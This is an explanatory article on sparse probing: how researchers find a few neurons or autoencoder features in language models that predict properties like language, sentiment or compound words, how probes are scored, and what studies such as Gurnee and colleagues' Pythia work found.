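# Sparse Probing: Can a Few Features of a Neural Network Reliably Reveal a Hidden Property?

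## What is a sparse probe, and what can it show?

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property of a neural network's input from the network's internal numbers. A sparse probe uses only a few of those numbers, sometimes just one. The property may be the language of a text, the sentiment of a film review or whether a statement is false. It is called hidden because the network does not output it. Most of this work concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text.

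Researchers like small subsets of features because a person can examine five features one at a time. A probe that uses thousands can succeed by combining weak signals from across the network, so its success doesn't show where the property is represented. It is harder to tell whether a small subset is reliable, because among thousands of candidate features, some will match the property by chance and others will track a word or topic that happened to occur with it in the data.

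### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Attention layers carry information between token positions. Feed-forward layers, usually called MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, process each token separately.

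The units of an MLP layer are its neurons. Neuron number i computes

a_i = φ(u_i · x + c_i)

where x is the residual stream after some rescaling, u_i is the neuron's own list of weights, c_i is a constant, and φ is a fixed curve that stays near zero for negative inputs and near the input itself for large positive ones. The result a_i is the neuron's activation on that token. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has a residual stream 2,304 numbers wide and, by the count in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), 239,616 MLP neurons. That makes 9,216 neurons in each of its 26 layers.

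### From a linear probe to a sparse one

To build a probe for French, a researcher collects texts, labels each one 1 (French) or 0 (not French), runs the model on them and records the activations of one layer. A linear probe turns the d activations of that layer into a probability:

s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is high for the French texts and low for the rest. This is ordinary logistic regression, and the language model does not change. A dense probe may use all d weights, while a k-sparse probe may have at most k nonzero weights. With k = 1, the probe is a cut-off on a single neuron.

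Finding the best few neurons for a sparse probe is hard, because one layer of Gemma-2-2B contains about 550 quadrillion sets of five neurons. Researchers therefore mostly use shortcuts, such as ranking neurons by how much their average activation differs between the two classes.

A probe needs one set of activations per example, but a text has many tokens. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) average the activations across tokens when the property belongs to the whole text. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) use the activations at the last token, when the model has processed everything before it. Averaging loses some detail, so a neuron that responds only to French nouns can look the same as one that responds to all French text.

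### Why a neuron might carry one meaning, and why it often does not

There is no general reason to expect a single coordinate of a vector to mean anything. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why with a thought experiment. Suppose the network applies only linear operations to a vector. Someone could multiply the vector by a matrix M and build the inverse of M into the next weights. The network would behave exactly as before, but each coordinate would hold a mixture of the original ones.

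MLP neurons are different because the curve φ acts on each of them separately, so scrambling them would change what the network computes. This makes features (the properties that a network represents) more likely to line up with single neurons, but doesn't guarantee it. The residual stream has no such curve, so in theory its coordinates should be arbitrary. In practice they are not entirely arbitrary, and Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm.

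Superposition has the opposite effect. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, though with some interference, where one active feature looks like slight activity in others. This interference does little harm when each feature is rarely active, because overlapping features then seldom occur together.

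Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, in which a network stores two features in one number. The features f₁ and f₂ are independent, and each equals 1 with a small probability p and 0 otherwise. The network stores h = f₁ − f₂, which is 1 when only the first feature is present and −1 when only the second is. The features are misread only when both are present and cancel out, which happens with probability p². A nonlinear probe that treats positive and negative values separately explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99% when p is 0.01. A linear probe explains at most 50%, however rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore score badly on a feature that the network stores well.

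Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. Superposition produces them, but so can a rotation of the feature directions relative to the neuron axes. If two features lie on perpendicular directions, each 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though the features do not overlap and no information is lost. A one-neuron probe scores lower in either case, so a researcher cannot tell the two cases apart from its score alone.

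### What a sparse autoencoder does

If features do not line up with neurons, one option is to look for better units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite an activation vector x as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. It has an encoding step and a reconstruction step:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrices E and D and the constants b and c come from training. Each column of D is a direction in the model's activation space, and the matching entry of z is the strength of that direction on the current input. One such entry, with its direction, is an SAE feature (many papers call it a latent). In the standard version, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out, training minimises the average of

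‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the entries of z, which pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Other versions drop the second term and keep only the largest entries of z.

*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses SAE dictionaries with about 32,000 features for a 768-dimensional stream in GPT-2, and about 16,000 for a 2,304-dimensional stream in its Gemma model. On average, only 59 to 141 features in the Gemma dictionaries are active on a given input, depending on the layer. This sparsity differs from that of a sparse probe because the SAE's active features can change from one input to the next, whereas the probe uses the same k features for all inputs.

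To build an SAE probe, Kantamneni and colleagues pass the activations through the encoder, keep the k features whose averages differ most between the two classes, and fit a logistic regression on those. The probe's input excludes the reconstruction error x − x̂, so the probe cannot use any information that the SAE leaves there. The SAE is also trained without labels, so its features need not be the ones that the language model uses. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 3,200 known features whose frequencies varied widely. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features while explaining 71% of the variance.

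### Scoring a probe

Suppose a probe for French scores 1,000 texts that played no part in its training, and 100 of them are French. Sorting the scores into three bands gives these (invented) counts:

| Probe's score | French | Not French |
|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 40 |
| Middle | 15 | 160 |
| Low | 5 | 700 |

Suppose the probe labels a text French whenever the score is high. Precision is the share of those labels that are correct, or 80 / (80 + 40) = 0.67. Recall is the share of French texts that the probe labels French, or 80 / (80 + 20) = 0.80. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.73. Plain accuracy is 94%, but labeling every text non-French would already give 90%.

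All these numbers depend on the cut-off, but AUC (the area under a curve that traces every possible cut-off) does not. AUC is the probability that a random French text scores higher than a random non-French one, with ties counting half. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one French and one non-French text. The French text scores higher in 79,300 pairs and ties in 9,100, so AUC is (79,300 + 4,550) / 90,000 = 0.93, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

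So the same probe scores 0.93 or 0.73 depending on the measure, and the gap widens when the property is rare. With 100 French texts among 10,000 and the same error rates, AUC stays at 0.93 while precision falls to 0.15. This matters to anyone who wants to use a probe to detect rare events. Kantamneni and colleagues report AUC, while Gurnee and colleagues prefer F1 and also use its two components, precision and recall, as clues to what a neuron responds to. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron responds to something broader than the label, or to several unrelated things. The reverse suggests something narrower, such as French nouns only.

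The scores mean little unless they come from held-out data, which are examples the researcher did not use to pick the units or fit the weights. Kantamneni and colleagues chose each probe's settings by cross-validation and measured the final AUC on a separate test set, which had 1,945 examples on average. They point out that if they had tried many SAEs and kept whichever did best on the test set, that selection alone could have made SAEs look better than the alternatives.

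### A short history

Researchers found meaningful single units well before they had a method for searching for them. In 2015 Karpathy and colleagues described units in a language model that tracked the position within a line or the inside of a quotation. In 2017 Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever reported a "sentiment neuron" in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), it held almost all of the sentiment signal in their model. By 2022 there was enough neuron-level work for Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi to survey it in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, and in the same year Elhage and colleagues proposed a theory of why neurons that each track one property might be the exception. In 2023 Gurnee and colleagues made the search systematic, using sparse probes for more than 100 properties in seven models.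 Researchers were also turning from neurons to directions in activation space. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* traced sentiment in a range of models mostly to a single direction, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) proposed SAEs as a way to find such directions without labels. Since 2024 researchers have trained probes on SAE features too. Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 datasets for this purpose, and *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses 113 binary probes, with k set to one and five, to compare newer kinds of dictionary.

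### Four claims that a good score may seem to support

When a small subset predicts a property well, a reader may draw any of four conclusions:

- The subset predicts the property.
- The subset is special, in that other subsets of the same size do worse.
- The subset tracks the property itself and not a correlate, something that merely goes along with it in the data.
- The model uses the subset when it produces its output.

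Held-out accuracy shows only that a probe can predict a property on data like the test data. The sentiment neuron helps illustrate why, because other researchers later analyzed it in detail.

A sparse probe can predict a property accurately from very few units. Radford and colleagues trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. A threshold on one unit's value then classified IMDB film reviews with 92.30% test accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all the units. They concluded that this unit held almost all the information the model retained about sentiment.

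Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, showed that this does not follow. On a set of short film reviews, the neuron alone gave 88.52% accuracy and all the units together gave 91.76%. When they removed the neuron and retrained the classifier on the other 4,095 units, accuracy was 91.87%. They also drew 1,000 random groups of 100 units, and most groups beat the neuron. That last comparison is a little unfair because it compares 100 units with one. It refutes the idea that sentiment sits in one place, but the neuron could still be the best single unit. The fair test of whether a subset is special is to compare it with others of the same size, and they found a few single units that rivalled the neuron.

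Whether a probe tracks the property depends heavily on the examples. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a probe for politicians. If the data contrast politicians' names with other people's, a neuron for politics in general will pass. If the data contrast them with random words, a neuron for people of any kind will pass. Held-out examples from the same collection share the flaw, so they cannot expose it. Donnelly and Roegiest changed the data instead, adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every short test review. Accuracy for the classifier on all the units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, barely better than a coin toss. That classifier read the network's state after the last character, and evidently it leaned on how a review ended. A classifier that averaged the units over the whole review held up, at 89.13%. (The test covered the full set of units, so it does not show how the sentiment neuron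 would have fared alone.)

There is fairly good evidence that the language model uses the sentiment neuron. Radford and colleagues held the neuron at a fixed positive or negative value while the network wrote new reviews, and the reviews mostly came out positive or negative to match. An accuracy score can't provide this kind of evidence, which comes from changing the network and observing its output. The deletion by Donnelly and Roegiest doesn't contradict this result, because they removed the neuron from the classifier and left the language model unchanged. It shows that the classifier can do without the neuron. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels and place a successful probe on the lowest two, which are that the activations contain information about the property and that a reader of a stated type can recover it. They ask for an intervention before anyone claims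 that the model uses the information, partly because a linear probe can read many properties of the input even from networks with random, untrained weights.

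## How is a small subset chosen from thousands of units?

To build a k-sparse probe, a researcher has to find the k of a layer's d units that predict the property best. The number of possible sets is "d choose k":

d! / (k! (d − k)!)

The number of possible sets grows very quickly with the size of the set. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, going from five neurons to six multiplies it by about 1,500, to roughly 850 quintillion. Testing every set would mean training a probe on each one. Even smaller models have too many sets to test. BERT, an older language model, represents each token with 768 numbers. In *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) note that the subsets of those numbers far outnumber the atoms in the observable universe.

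The problem is also NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. NP-hardness describes the worst case, and real data are often easier. Practical methods differ mainly in whether they judge each unit alone or in combination with others.

### Scoring each unit alone

The simplest method ranks units by the difference between their class means. For unit j,

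score_j = |average activation on positive examples − average activation on negative examples|

Finding the k units with the highest scores takes one pass through the data. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) extends the method to properties with more than two values, such as grammatical case, by adding up the differences over every pair of values.

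The difference in means depends on the scale of a neuron's activations, so a neuron with a wide range can score highly even if the two classes overlap heavily. The F-statistic corrects for this by comparing the variation between the classes with the variation within them.

Mutual information measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the label:

I(a_j; y) = H(y) − H(y | a_j)

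H(y) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(y | a_j) is what remains once the activation is known. Mutual information can catch patterns that a difference in means misses. Suppose a neuron's activation is either very high or very low on French text and in between on everything else. Its two class means could be equal even though its activation identifies French almost perfectly. But a logistic regression on that neuron has only one cut-off, so the final probe could not use the pattern. That may be why mutual information brought no improvement in Gurnee and colleagues' tests, where it took about 100 times as long as the difference in means.

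### Why the best units may not make the best set

All of these scores ignore how units work together. A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose each unit's activations follow a bell curve with variance 1 in both classes, and only the means differ. Write δ₁ and δ₂ for the differences in means of two units, and ρ for the correlation between their noise (the variation within a class). The best linear probe on both units separates the classes by a distance D, where

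D² = (δ₁² + δ₂² − 2ρδ₁δ₂) / (1 − ρ²)

AUC = Φ(D/√2)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The √2 appears because AUC compares two examples, each with its own noise.

Unit 1 has δ₁ = 2, so on its own it gives an AUC of Φ(1.41) = 0.92. Here is what happens with three different choices for the second unit:

| Second unit | δ₂ | ρ | AUC of second unit alone | AUC of both |
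|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate of unit 1 | 1.9 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Weak but independent | 1 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| No information, shared noise | 0 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

A ranking by class means would pick the near-duplicate, which is the worst of the three. The best is a unit that says nothing about the property. Rewriting the formula helps explain this:

D² = δ₁² + (δ₂ − ρδ₁)² / (1 − ρ²)

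The second term is the gain from adding unit 2. It is zero when δ₂ equals ρδ₁, which is the difference in means that unit 2 would have if that difference came entirely from its correlation with unit 1. The near-duplicate has this value, since 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. For the uninformative unit, the gain is 1.6² / 0.36, or about 7.1, which raises D² from 4 to 11.1.

For example, unit 1 might respond to both French and recipes, while unit 2 responds only to recipes, which are equally common in French and other languages. Unit 2 alone doesn't indicate whether a text is French, but subtracting its activation from unit 1's removes much of the response to recipes. The best probe gives the two units weights in the ratio 1 to −0.8. Polysemantic neurons could plausibly create this situation often.

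The benefit depends on strongly correlated noise, though. With ρ = 0.3, the same uninformative unit would raise AUC only to 0.93. If the correlation vanished on new data, the probe with weights 1 and −0.8 would have an AUC of 0.87, worse than unit 1 alone.

### Penalized regression

A regression on all units at once accounts for combinations of units because it fits their weights together. To make it select units, researchers add a penalty on the weights. The lasso method uses the L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. This penalty pulls every weight toward zero with the same force, however small the weight is. A unit therefore gets a nonzero weight only if it reduces the prediction error faster than the penalty grows, and most units don't. To get exactly k units, Gurnee and colleagues rank neurons by the size of their weights in such a probe, keep the top k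 and fit a new logistic regression on those.

The elastic net adds a second penalty, called L2, on the squares of the weights. It chooses w and b to minimize

(1/n) Σᵢ loss(yᵢ, w·aᵢ + b) + λ₁ Σⱼ |wⱼ| + λ₂ Σⱼ wⱼ²

Here aᵢ holds the activations on example i, yᵢ is its label, and the loss measures how badly the prediction fits. Ordinary linear regression uses the squared error, while probes for yes-or-no properties usually use the logistic loss. Researchers also use the elastic net to select the DNA sites in epigenetic clocks, formulas that estimate age.

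The two penalties treat correlated units differently. Suppose two units are identical and their weights in the probe must sum to W. The L1 penalty is λ₁W whether one unit carries all the weight or they share it. The L2 penalty is λ₂W² if one unit carries all the weight, but half that if they share it equally. So the lasso may keep one unit and drop the other more or less arbitrarily, while the elastic net keeps both. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, call this a grouping effect, in which strongly correlated predictors tend to enter or leave the model together. They recommend the elastic net especially when there are many more predictors than observations, which is common in probing.

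Grouping is less helpful for ranking units. If five near-copies split a weight of 1.5, each gets 0.3 and ranks below a less useful unit with a weight of 0.5. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, suspect that, for reasons like this, rankings by weight are less robust than rankings by performance. The weights also depend on each unit's variance and on the strength of the penalty, though the penalty's strength may matter little in practice. Stańczak and colleagues set both λ₁ and λ₂ to 0.00001 and found that other values made little difference unless they were extreme.

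Gurnee and colleagues partly avoid this problem with adaptive thresholding. They fit an elastic net probe on many neurons, keep the neurons with the largest weights, refit the probe on those, and repeat until only k remain. When one of five near-copies is dropped, refitting shifts its weight to the other four. A noise-canceling neuron also has a good chance of being kept, since it starts in the same probe as its partner. A single run produces a probe for every size along the way.

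The method cannot bring back a neuron it has dropped. If one round removes too many neurons, it can remove a whole group of near-copies before any of them has gained weight. Still, the method resembles recursive feature elimination, which Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys (2017), in *Sparse Classification*, count among the most successful greedy methods for choosing features.

### Adding one unit at a time

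Forward greedy search goes in the opposite direction, adding units one at a time. It tries every unit alone and keeps the best one, then tries each remaining unit together with that one, and so on. In the example above, it would find the noise-canceling unit at the second step. But the search takes a lot of computation. Picking 50 of BERT's 768 dimensions for a single property requires training 768 + 767 + … + 719 = 37,175 probes.

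Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoid the retraining by using a probe based on the Gaussian distribution (the bell curve in several dimensions). For a property such as verb tense, the procedure is:

1. For each value v of the property, such as past or present, estimate the average activation vector μ_v and the covariance matrix Σ_v over all 768 dimensions.
2. To evaluate a subset C, take only the entries of μ_v and Σ_v that belong to C. For a Gaussian, these are exactly the parameters of the distribution over that subset, so there is nothing to refit.
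3. Use Bayes' rule to turn these distributions into a probability for each value, given the activations in C.
4. Add the dimension that gives the correct labels of held-out examples the highest probability, and repeat until there are 50 dimensions.

In symbols, step 3 is

p(v | a_C) = p(v) N(a_C; μ_v,C, Σ_v,C) / Σ_u p(u) N(a_C; μ_u,C, Σ_u,C)

where N is the Gaussian density and u runs over all values of the property. Because each value has its own covariance matrix, the boundary between classes can be curved, which a linear probe doesn't allow.

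The method's main weakness is that it assumes activations are Gaussian. Stańczak and colleagues tested it on random subsets of BERT's dimensions, using a measure on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than knowing only how common each value is. At 50 dimensions the Gaussian probe averaged −1.20. Its accuracy held up much better, so the problem was largely that it was very confident when it was wrong. MLP neurons would probably fit the assumption even worse, because their activations tend to cluster near zero.

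Stańczak and colleagues propose a different way to avoid retraining. They train one linear probe while repeatedly setting randomly chosen units to zero, so that the same weights work reasonably well for any subset. But in a comparison on six properties, the better of their two versions scored 0.21 on random sets of 50 units, while a probe retrained for each set scored 0.36.

Greedy search can miss the best set even with a perfect probe. Suppose the layer in the example also contains two units that each have δ = 1, with noise correlated at −0.9 between them and independent of unit 1. Adding the two units cancels most of their noise, and the pair reaches an AUC of 0.999. Greedy search would start with unit 1, the best single unit, and end up with a pair whose AUC is 0.99.

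Antverg and Belinkov ranked neurons in a multilingual version of BERT for grammatical properties in nine languages. With few neurons, a linear probe did better on the Gaussian method's choices than on its own highest-weighted neurons, but its own ranking eventually did better as the number of neurons, k, grew. They suggest the Gaussian method fell behind because its greedy search considers a smaller share of the possible sets as k grows, and because its Gaussian assumption also leads to poor choices. They tested each ranking with more than one probe because a good classifier can perform well even when the ranking is poor.

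### Searching with a guarantee

It is sometimes possible to prove that a subset is the best without trying every other one. Gurnee and colleagues call this optimal sparse probing, and they take the algorithm from Bertsimas and colleagues. The problem is to minimize

Σᵢ loss(yᵢ, w·aᵢ + b) + (1/2γ) Σⱼ wⱼ²

with at most k nonzero weights. The constant γ controls the L2 penalty, which is weaker when γ is larger.

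Let s be a list of d switches, with 1 for each unit in the subset and 0 for the rest, and let c(s) be the lowest value that the objective can reach with those units. Bertsimas and colleagues rewrite c so that it also makes sense for switches between 0 and 1, and prove that it is then convex, or bowl-shaped. A bowl never dips below a flat surface that touches it at one point. So after fitting a probe on one subset t, the algorithm has a lower limit for every other subset:

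c(s) ≥ c(t) + Σⱼ gⱼ(sⱼ − tⱼ)

The slopes gⱼ come from the same fit:

gⱼ = −(γ/2)(Σᵢ αᵢaᵢⱼ)²

where aᵢⱼ is the activation of unit j on example i. The number αᵢ is close to zero if the probe already classifies example i correctly with confidence. A unit therefore has a steep slope if its activations line up with the probe's remaining errors. One fit gives slopes for all d units, including those outside the subset.

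The search then goes as follows:

1. Start from a guess, such as the lasso's choice, fit a probe and record the lower limit that it gives (called a cut).
2. Use a standard optimization program to find the subset with the lowest value that all the cuts so far allow. This step needs no new probes.
3. Fit a probe on that subset and add its cut.
4. Repeat until the lowest value that the cuts allow is no better than the best subset already found.

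At that point no other subset can do better. Bertsimas and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 1,000 features, of which 30 determined the label. More data made the search easier. With few examples it needed thousands of cuts and reached its three-minute limit, while with many examples it needed fewer than 20 cuts and finished in seconds. In one run that they traced in detail, the algorithm found the best subset early and spent most of its time proving it was the best. A search that is stopped early may therefore be more likely to lack this proof than to have missed the best subset.

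In another comparison, each method chose its own number of features. As the number of examples grew, the exact search settled on the 30 correct features, while the lasso found those 30 but kept adding false ones. On real data from 1,145 lung cancer patients, the exact search distinguished two types of tumor with an AUC of 0.982 using 50 genes, and the lasso reached 0.987 using 171. Later work has made exact-style search more practical. *Fast Sparse Classification for Generalized Linear and Additive Models* (2022) reports substantial speedups over other methods for finding the best subset.

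### What the extra work buys

Gurnee and colleagues compared several of these methods across their models and properties, using the best layer for each combination. These are the average F1 scores on held-out data:

| Method | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 8 | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in class means | 0.832 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
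| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Logistic regression weights | 0.818 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

Selecting neurons by difference in means works as well as any other method for one neuron but falls slightly behind for larger sets. This makes sense because redundancy between neurons doesn't matter when selecting just one. The gap is only 1.6 points at k = 8, which is small for a method that takes a fraction of a second.

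However, this comparison probably understates what a joint search can do. Before running any method, Gurnee and colleagues discarded all but the 1,024 neurons with the largest differences in means, and for optimal sparse probing they kept only 50. A neuron like the noise-canceling one in the example has no difference in means, so it would probably never reach the search. The filter made the search practical, since 50 neurons contain only about 2.1 million sets of five. But the proof of optimality then covers only those 50 neurons, and only the training loss with a particular L2 penalty, which often has to be fairly strong for the search to finish quickly. There is no proof when the search hits its 60-second limit, as it often did for larger k.

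They recommend the difference in means when speed matters most, adaptive thresholding for exploring many values of k, and optimal sparse probing when a guarantee of optimality is worth the computing time. They also suggest combining methods, using a fast one to find promising neurons and layers and an exact search to refine the choice. This seems sensible for finding neurons that respond to a property. If the goal is only the most accurate small probe, filtering first by the weights of a dense probe might be better, because it could keep noise-canceling neurons.

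### A large weight does not mean that a unit encodes the property

A unit can have a large weight in a probe without representing the property. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) argue this point for brain imaging in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Researchers in that field train the same kinds of linear classifier on signals from electrodes or scanners. In the paper's simplest example, one channel records a brain signal plus interference from the heartbeat, and a second channel records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the brain signal perfectly, so the two channels have weights of equal size even though the second contains none of the brain signal.

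The uninformative channel can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label and the second only 0.04. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and the classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the label. They conclude that nonzero weights on both channels imply only that at least one of them contains the signal.

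Whether this is a problem depends on the purpose. Someone building a device that lets a paralyzed patient communicate wants accurate predictions and can use the second channel. But a surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know where the signal comes from, and the weights could indicate the wrong place.

Small weights can mislead too. In the earlier example, the best probe gives the near-duplicate a weight of exactly zero, although that unit alone reaches an AUC of 0.91. Its weight is zero because unit 1 already provides the same information about the property.

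Haufe and colleagues propose converting the weights into an activation pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. For a single property, this amounts to measuring how each unit varies with the probe's output:

pattern_j = Cov(a_j, s) / Var(s)

where s is the probe's score. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a recent brain-imaging study, uses the covariance in this way because the weights of its prediction models can't be interpreted directly.

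Under the worked example's assumptions, the pattern for the noise-canceling unit is zero, and the patterns for unit 1 and its near-duplicate are in the ratio 2 to 1.9. The units' differences in class means have the same proportions. Ranking units by this difference is the crudest method and can choose a poor set for prediction, but it better identifies which units vary with the property. A researcher claiming that a neuron responds to French should show how its activations differ between French and other texts, whatever its weight in the probe.

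## How much can a few neurons reveal?

One neuron can be enough to distinguish French from other languages, but a probe for false statements may need about a thousand neurons. Much of the systematic evidence comes from two studies of small models, one from 2020 and one from 2023. Since late 2025, researchers have applied similar methods to newer models and to the harder problem of detecting whether a model made up its answer.

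### Grammar in 36 languages

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used their Gaussian probe to look for grammatical attributes such as tense, number and case in 36 languages. They compared multilingual versions of BERT and fastText. FastText gives each word one fixed vector, while BERT computes a new vector each time the word appears in a sentence. The units they studied were dimensions of these vectors (from the final layer in BERT's case), not MLP neurons.

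The main score was mutual information divided by the total uncertainty about the attribute, so a perfect score is 1. For Latin, the probe averaged just over 65% accuracy, but always guessing the most common value would have done about as well, and the score was close to zero.

With two dimensions, fastText averaged 0.306 across all languages and attributes, about twice as much as BERT, although BERT did better on the Indic languages. With 50 dimensions, the average gap fell to 0.053. BERT then did better on animacy, gender and number, and fastText did better on the other attributes. FastText needed roughly 10 dimensions to encode an attribute, and BERT needed about 35 of its 768. Some attributes needed fewer, and two BERT dimensions largely separated past from present tense in English.

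Extra dimensions stopped helping much after 35, but the probe was not necessarily close to perfect at that point. Part of the leveling off may come from the Gaussian assumption, since the estimates for some attributes started to fall as the probe received more dimensions. It is somewhat reassuring that 50 dimensions gave about the same accuracy as the full vector.

### More than 100 properties in seven models

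Gurnee and colleagues studied MLP neurons in seven models from Pythia, a family that the research group EleutherAI trained on the same text in the same order. The smallest has 70 million parameters and 12,288 neurons, and the largest has 6.9 billion parameters and 524,288 neurons. Even the largest was less than a tenth the size of the leading models of 2023, so these results are now historical evidence about small models.

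The properties came in ten groups:

- the language of a text
- the programming language of a source file
- the collection that a document came from, such as patents or Wikipedia
- parts of speech
- grammatical relations between words
- word forms, such as verb tense
- plain features of the text, such as capital letters
- compound words
- elements of LaTeX, a typesetting language
- facts about people, such as occupation

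The researchers turned each property into a yes-or-no question and trained probes on every layer of every model. They used adaptive thresholding to reduce k, the number of neurons each probe used, from 256 to one. For each property, they took the highest F1 score that any layer achieved on held-out data, and they averaged these scores within each group. Using the same data to choose the best layer and to score it makes the results slightly too high. This effect is probably greater for the largest model, which has 32 layers to choose from, than for the smallest, which has six.

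### Three neurons for "social security"

A model processes "social security" as two tokens, although the phrase means something that neither word means alone. Gurnee and colleagues chose 21 such compounds. For each, they collected 2,000 short passages that ended with the compound, 4,000 that ended with its first word followed by a different second word, and 4,000 that ended with a different first word followed by its second word. The probe used the activations at the last token.

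Many single neurons scored almost perfectly on this test. But on a much wider range of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors" and to "International Coven". On a larger body of text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations came from German words starting with "Schönhe".

Three neurons in the same layer each responded more to "social security" than to pairs containing only one of its words, but each could respond even more strongly to something unrelated. The sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data.

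The sum works because the three neurons all respond to this phrase but have few others in common. Suppose (with invented numbers) that each neuron outputs 3 for "social security" and up to 5 for its own unrelated phrases. No cut-off on a single neuron can isolate "social security", but the sum is 9 for that phrase and at most 5 for a phrase that activates only one of the three. This arrangement suits two-word phrases because only one can end at any given token, so the neurons never have to represent two at once.

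This looks like superposition, but it could also mean that the features don't line up with the neurons. To test that, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the activations by random matrices and trained one-unit probes on the resulting coordinates. The 50 best neurons predicted the compounds better than the 50 best random coordinates, so the neurons seem to be meaningful units. Superposition also requires the model to represent more features than it has neurons. Gurnee and colleagues didn't measure this, but argued for it on the grounds that text contains an enormous number of names and phrases worth recognizing. Their conclusion seems very likely to be right.

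### Single neurons for French and Go code

Some features, such as language, describe a whole passage. Gurnee and colleagues expected a model to give each of these its own neuron, because confusing it with another feature would cause errors throughout the passage. They trained probes on average activations over European Parliament texts in nine languages, source files in nine programming languages, and documents from nine collections. Then they examined the activations token by token to check that a neuron that seemed to detect French wasn't detecting only French nouns.

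Some neurons were active almost only on one kind of text, such as French, code in the programming language Go, or US patent documents. Many programming languages use the word "return", but one neuron in the one-billion-parameter model was active on it only when the code was in Go. The neuron may help the model tell apart different uses of the same token.

The neurons did not match human categories exactly. Many of the code neurons were inactive in comments, and the French neuron responded to French names in texts in other languages. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a neuron could have a second meaning so rare that no practical sample of text would reveal it.

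They then set single neurons to zero and measured the model's loss, which rises as its next-token predictions get worse. Removing one neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The loss on other kinds of text barely changed. The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons, and other neurons probably carry much of the same information. So a neuron can identify French very well even if the model barely depends on it.

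### What changes as models grow

On average, larger models needed fewer neurons for a given level of accuracy, but this varied a lot between properties. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to read from a few neurons as the models grew. Model size made little difference for parts of speech and compound words. For some of the simplest text features, the smallest models gave the best results with few neurons.

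Gurnee and colleagues suggest that making a model larger can affect one-neuron probes in two opposite ways. A larger model can represent rarer features, so a fact with no neuron of its own in a small model may get one. But a larger model can also split a broad feature into narrower ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and words capitalized for emphasis online. A one-neuron probe for capital letters would then score worse on the larger model, even though that model represents capital letters in more detail.

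### Superposition or a compound concept?

Superposition could make a probe score badly with one neuron and well with three, as with "social security". But the same thing would happen if the property combined several simpler ones, each with its own neuron, as in Gurnee and colleagues' example of a living female soccer player.

A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose half the people in a dataset are women, half are living and a fifth are soccer players, all independently, so 5% are living female soccer players. Suppose also that the model has a perfect neuron for each of the three simple properties. The best single neuron is the one for soccer, which has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.25, for an F1 of 0.40. A probe that requires all three neurons to be active can reach an F1 of 1, even though each neuron has only one meaning.

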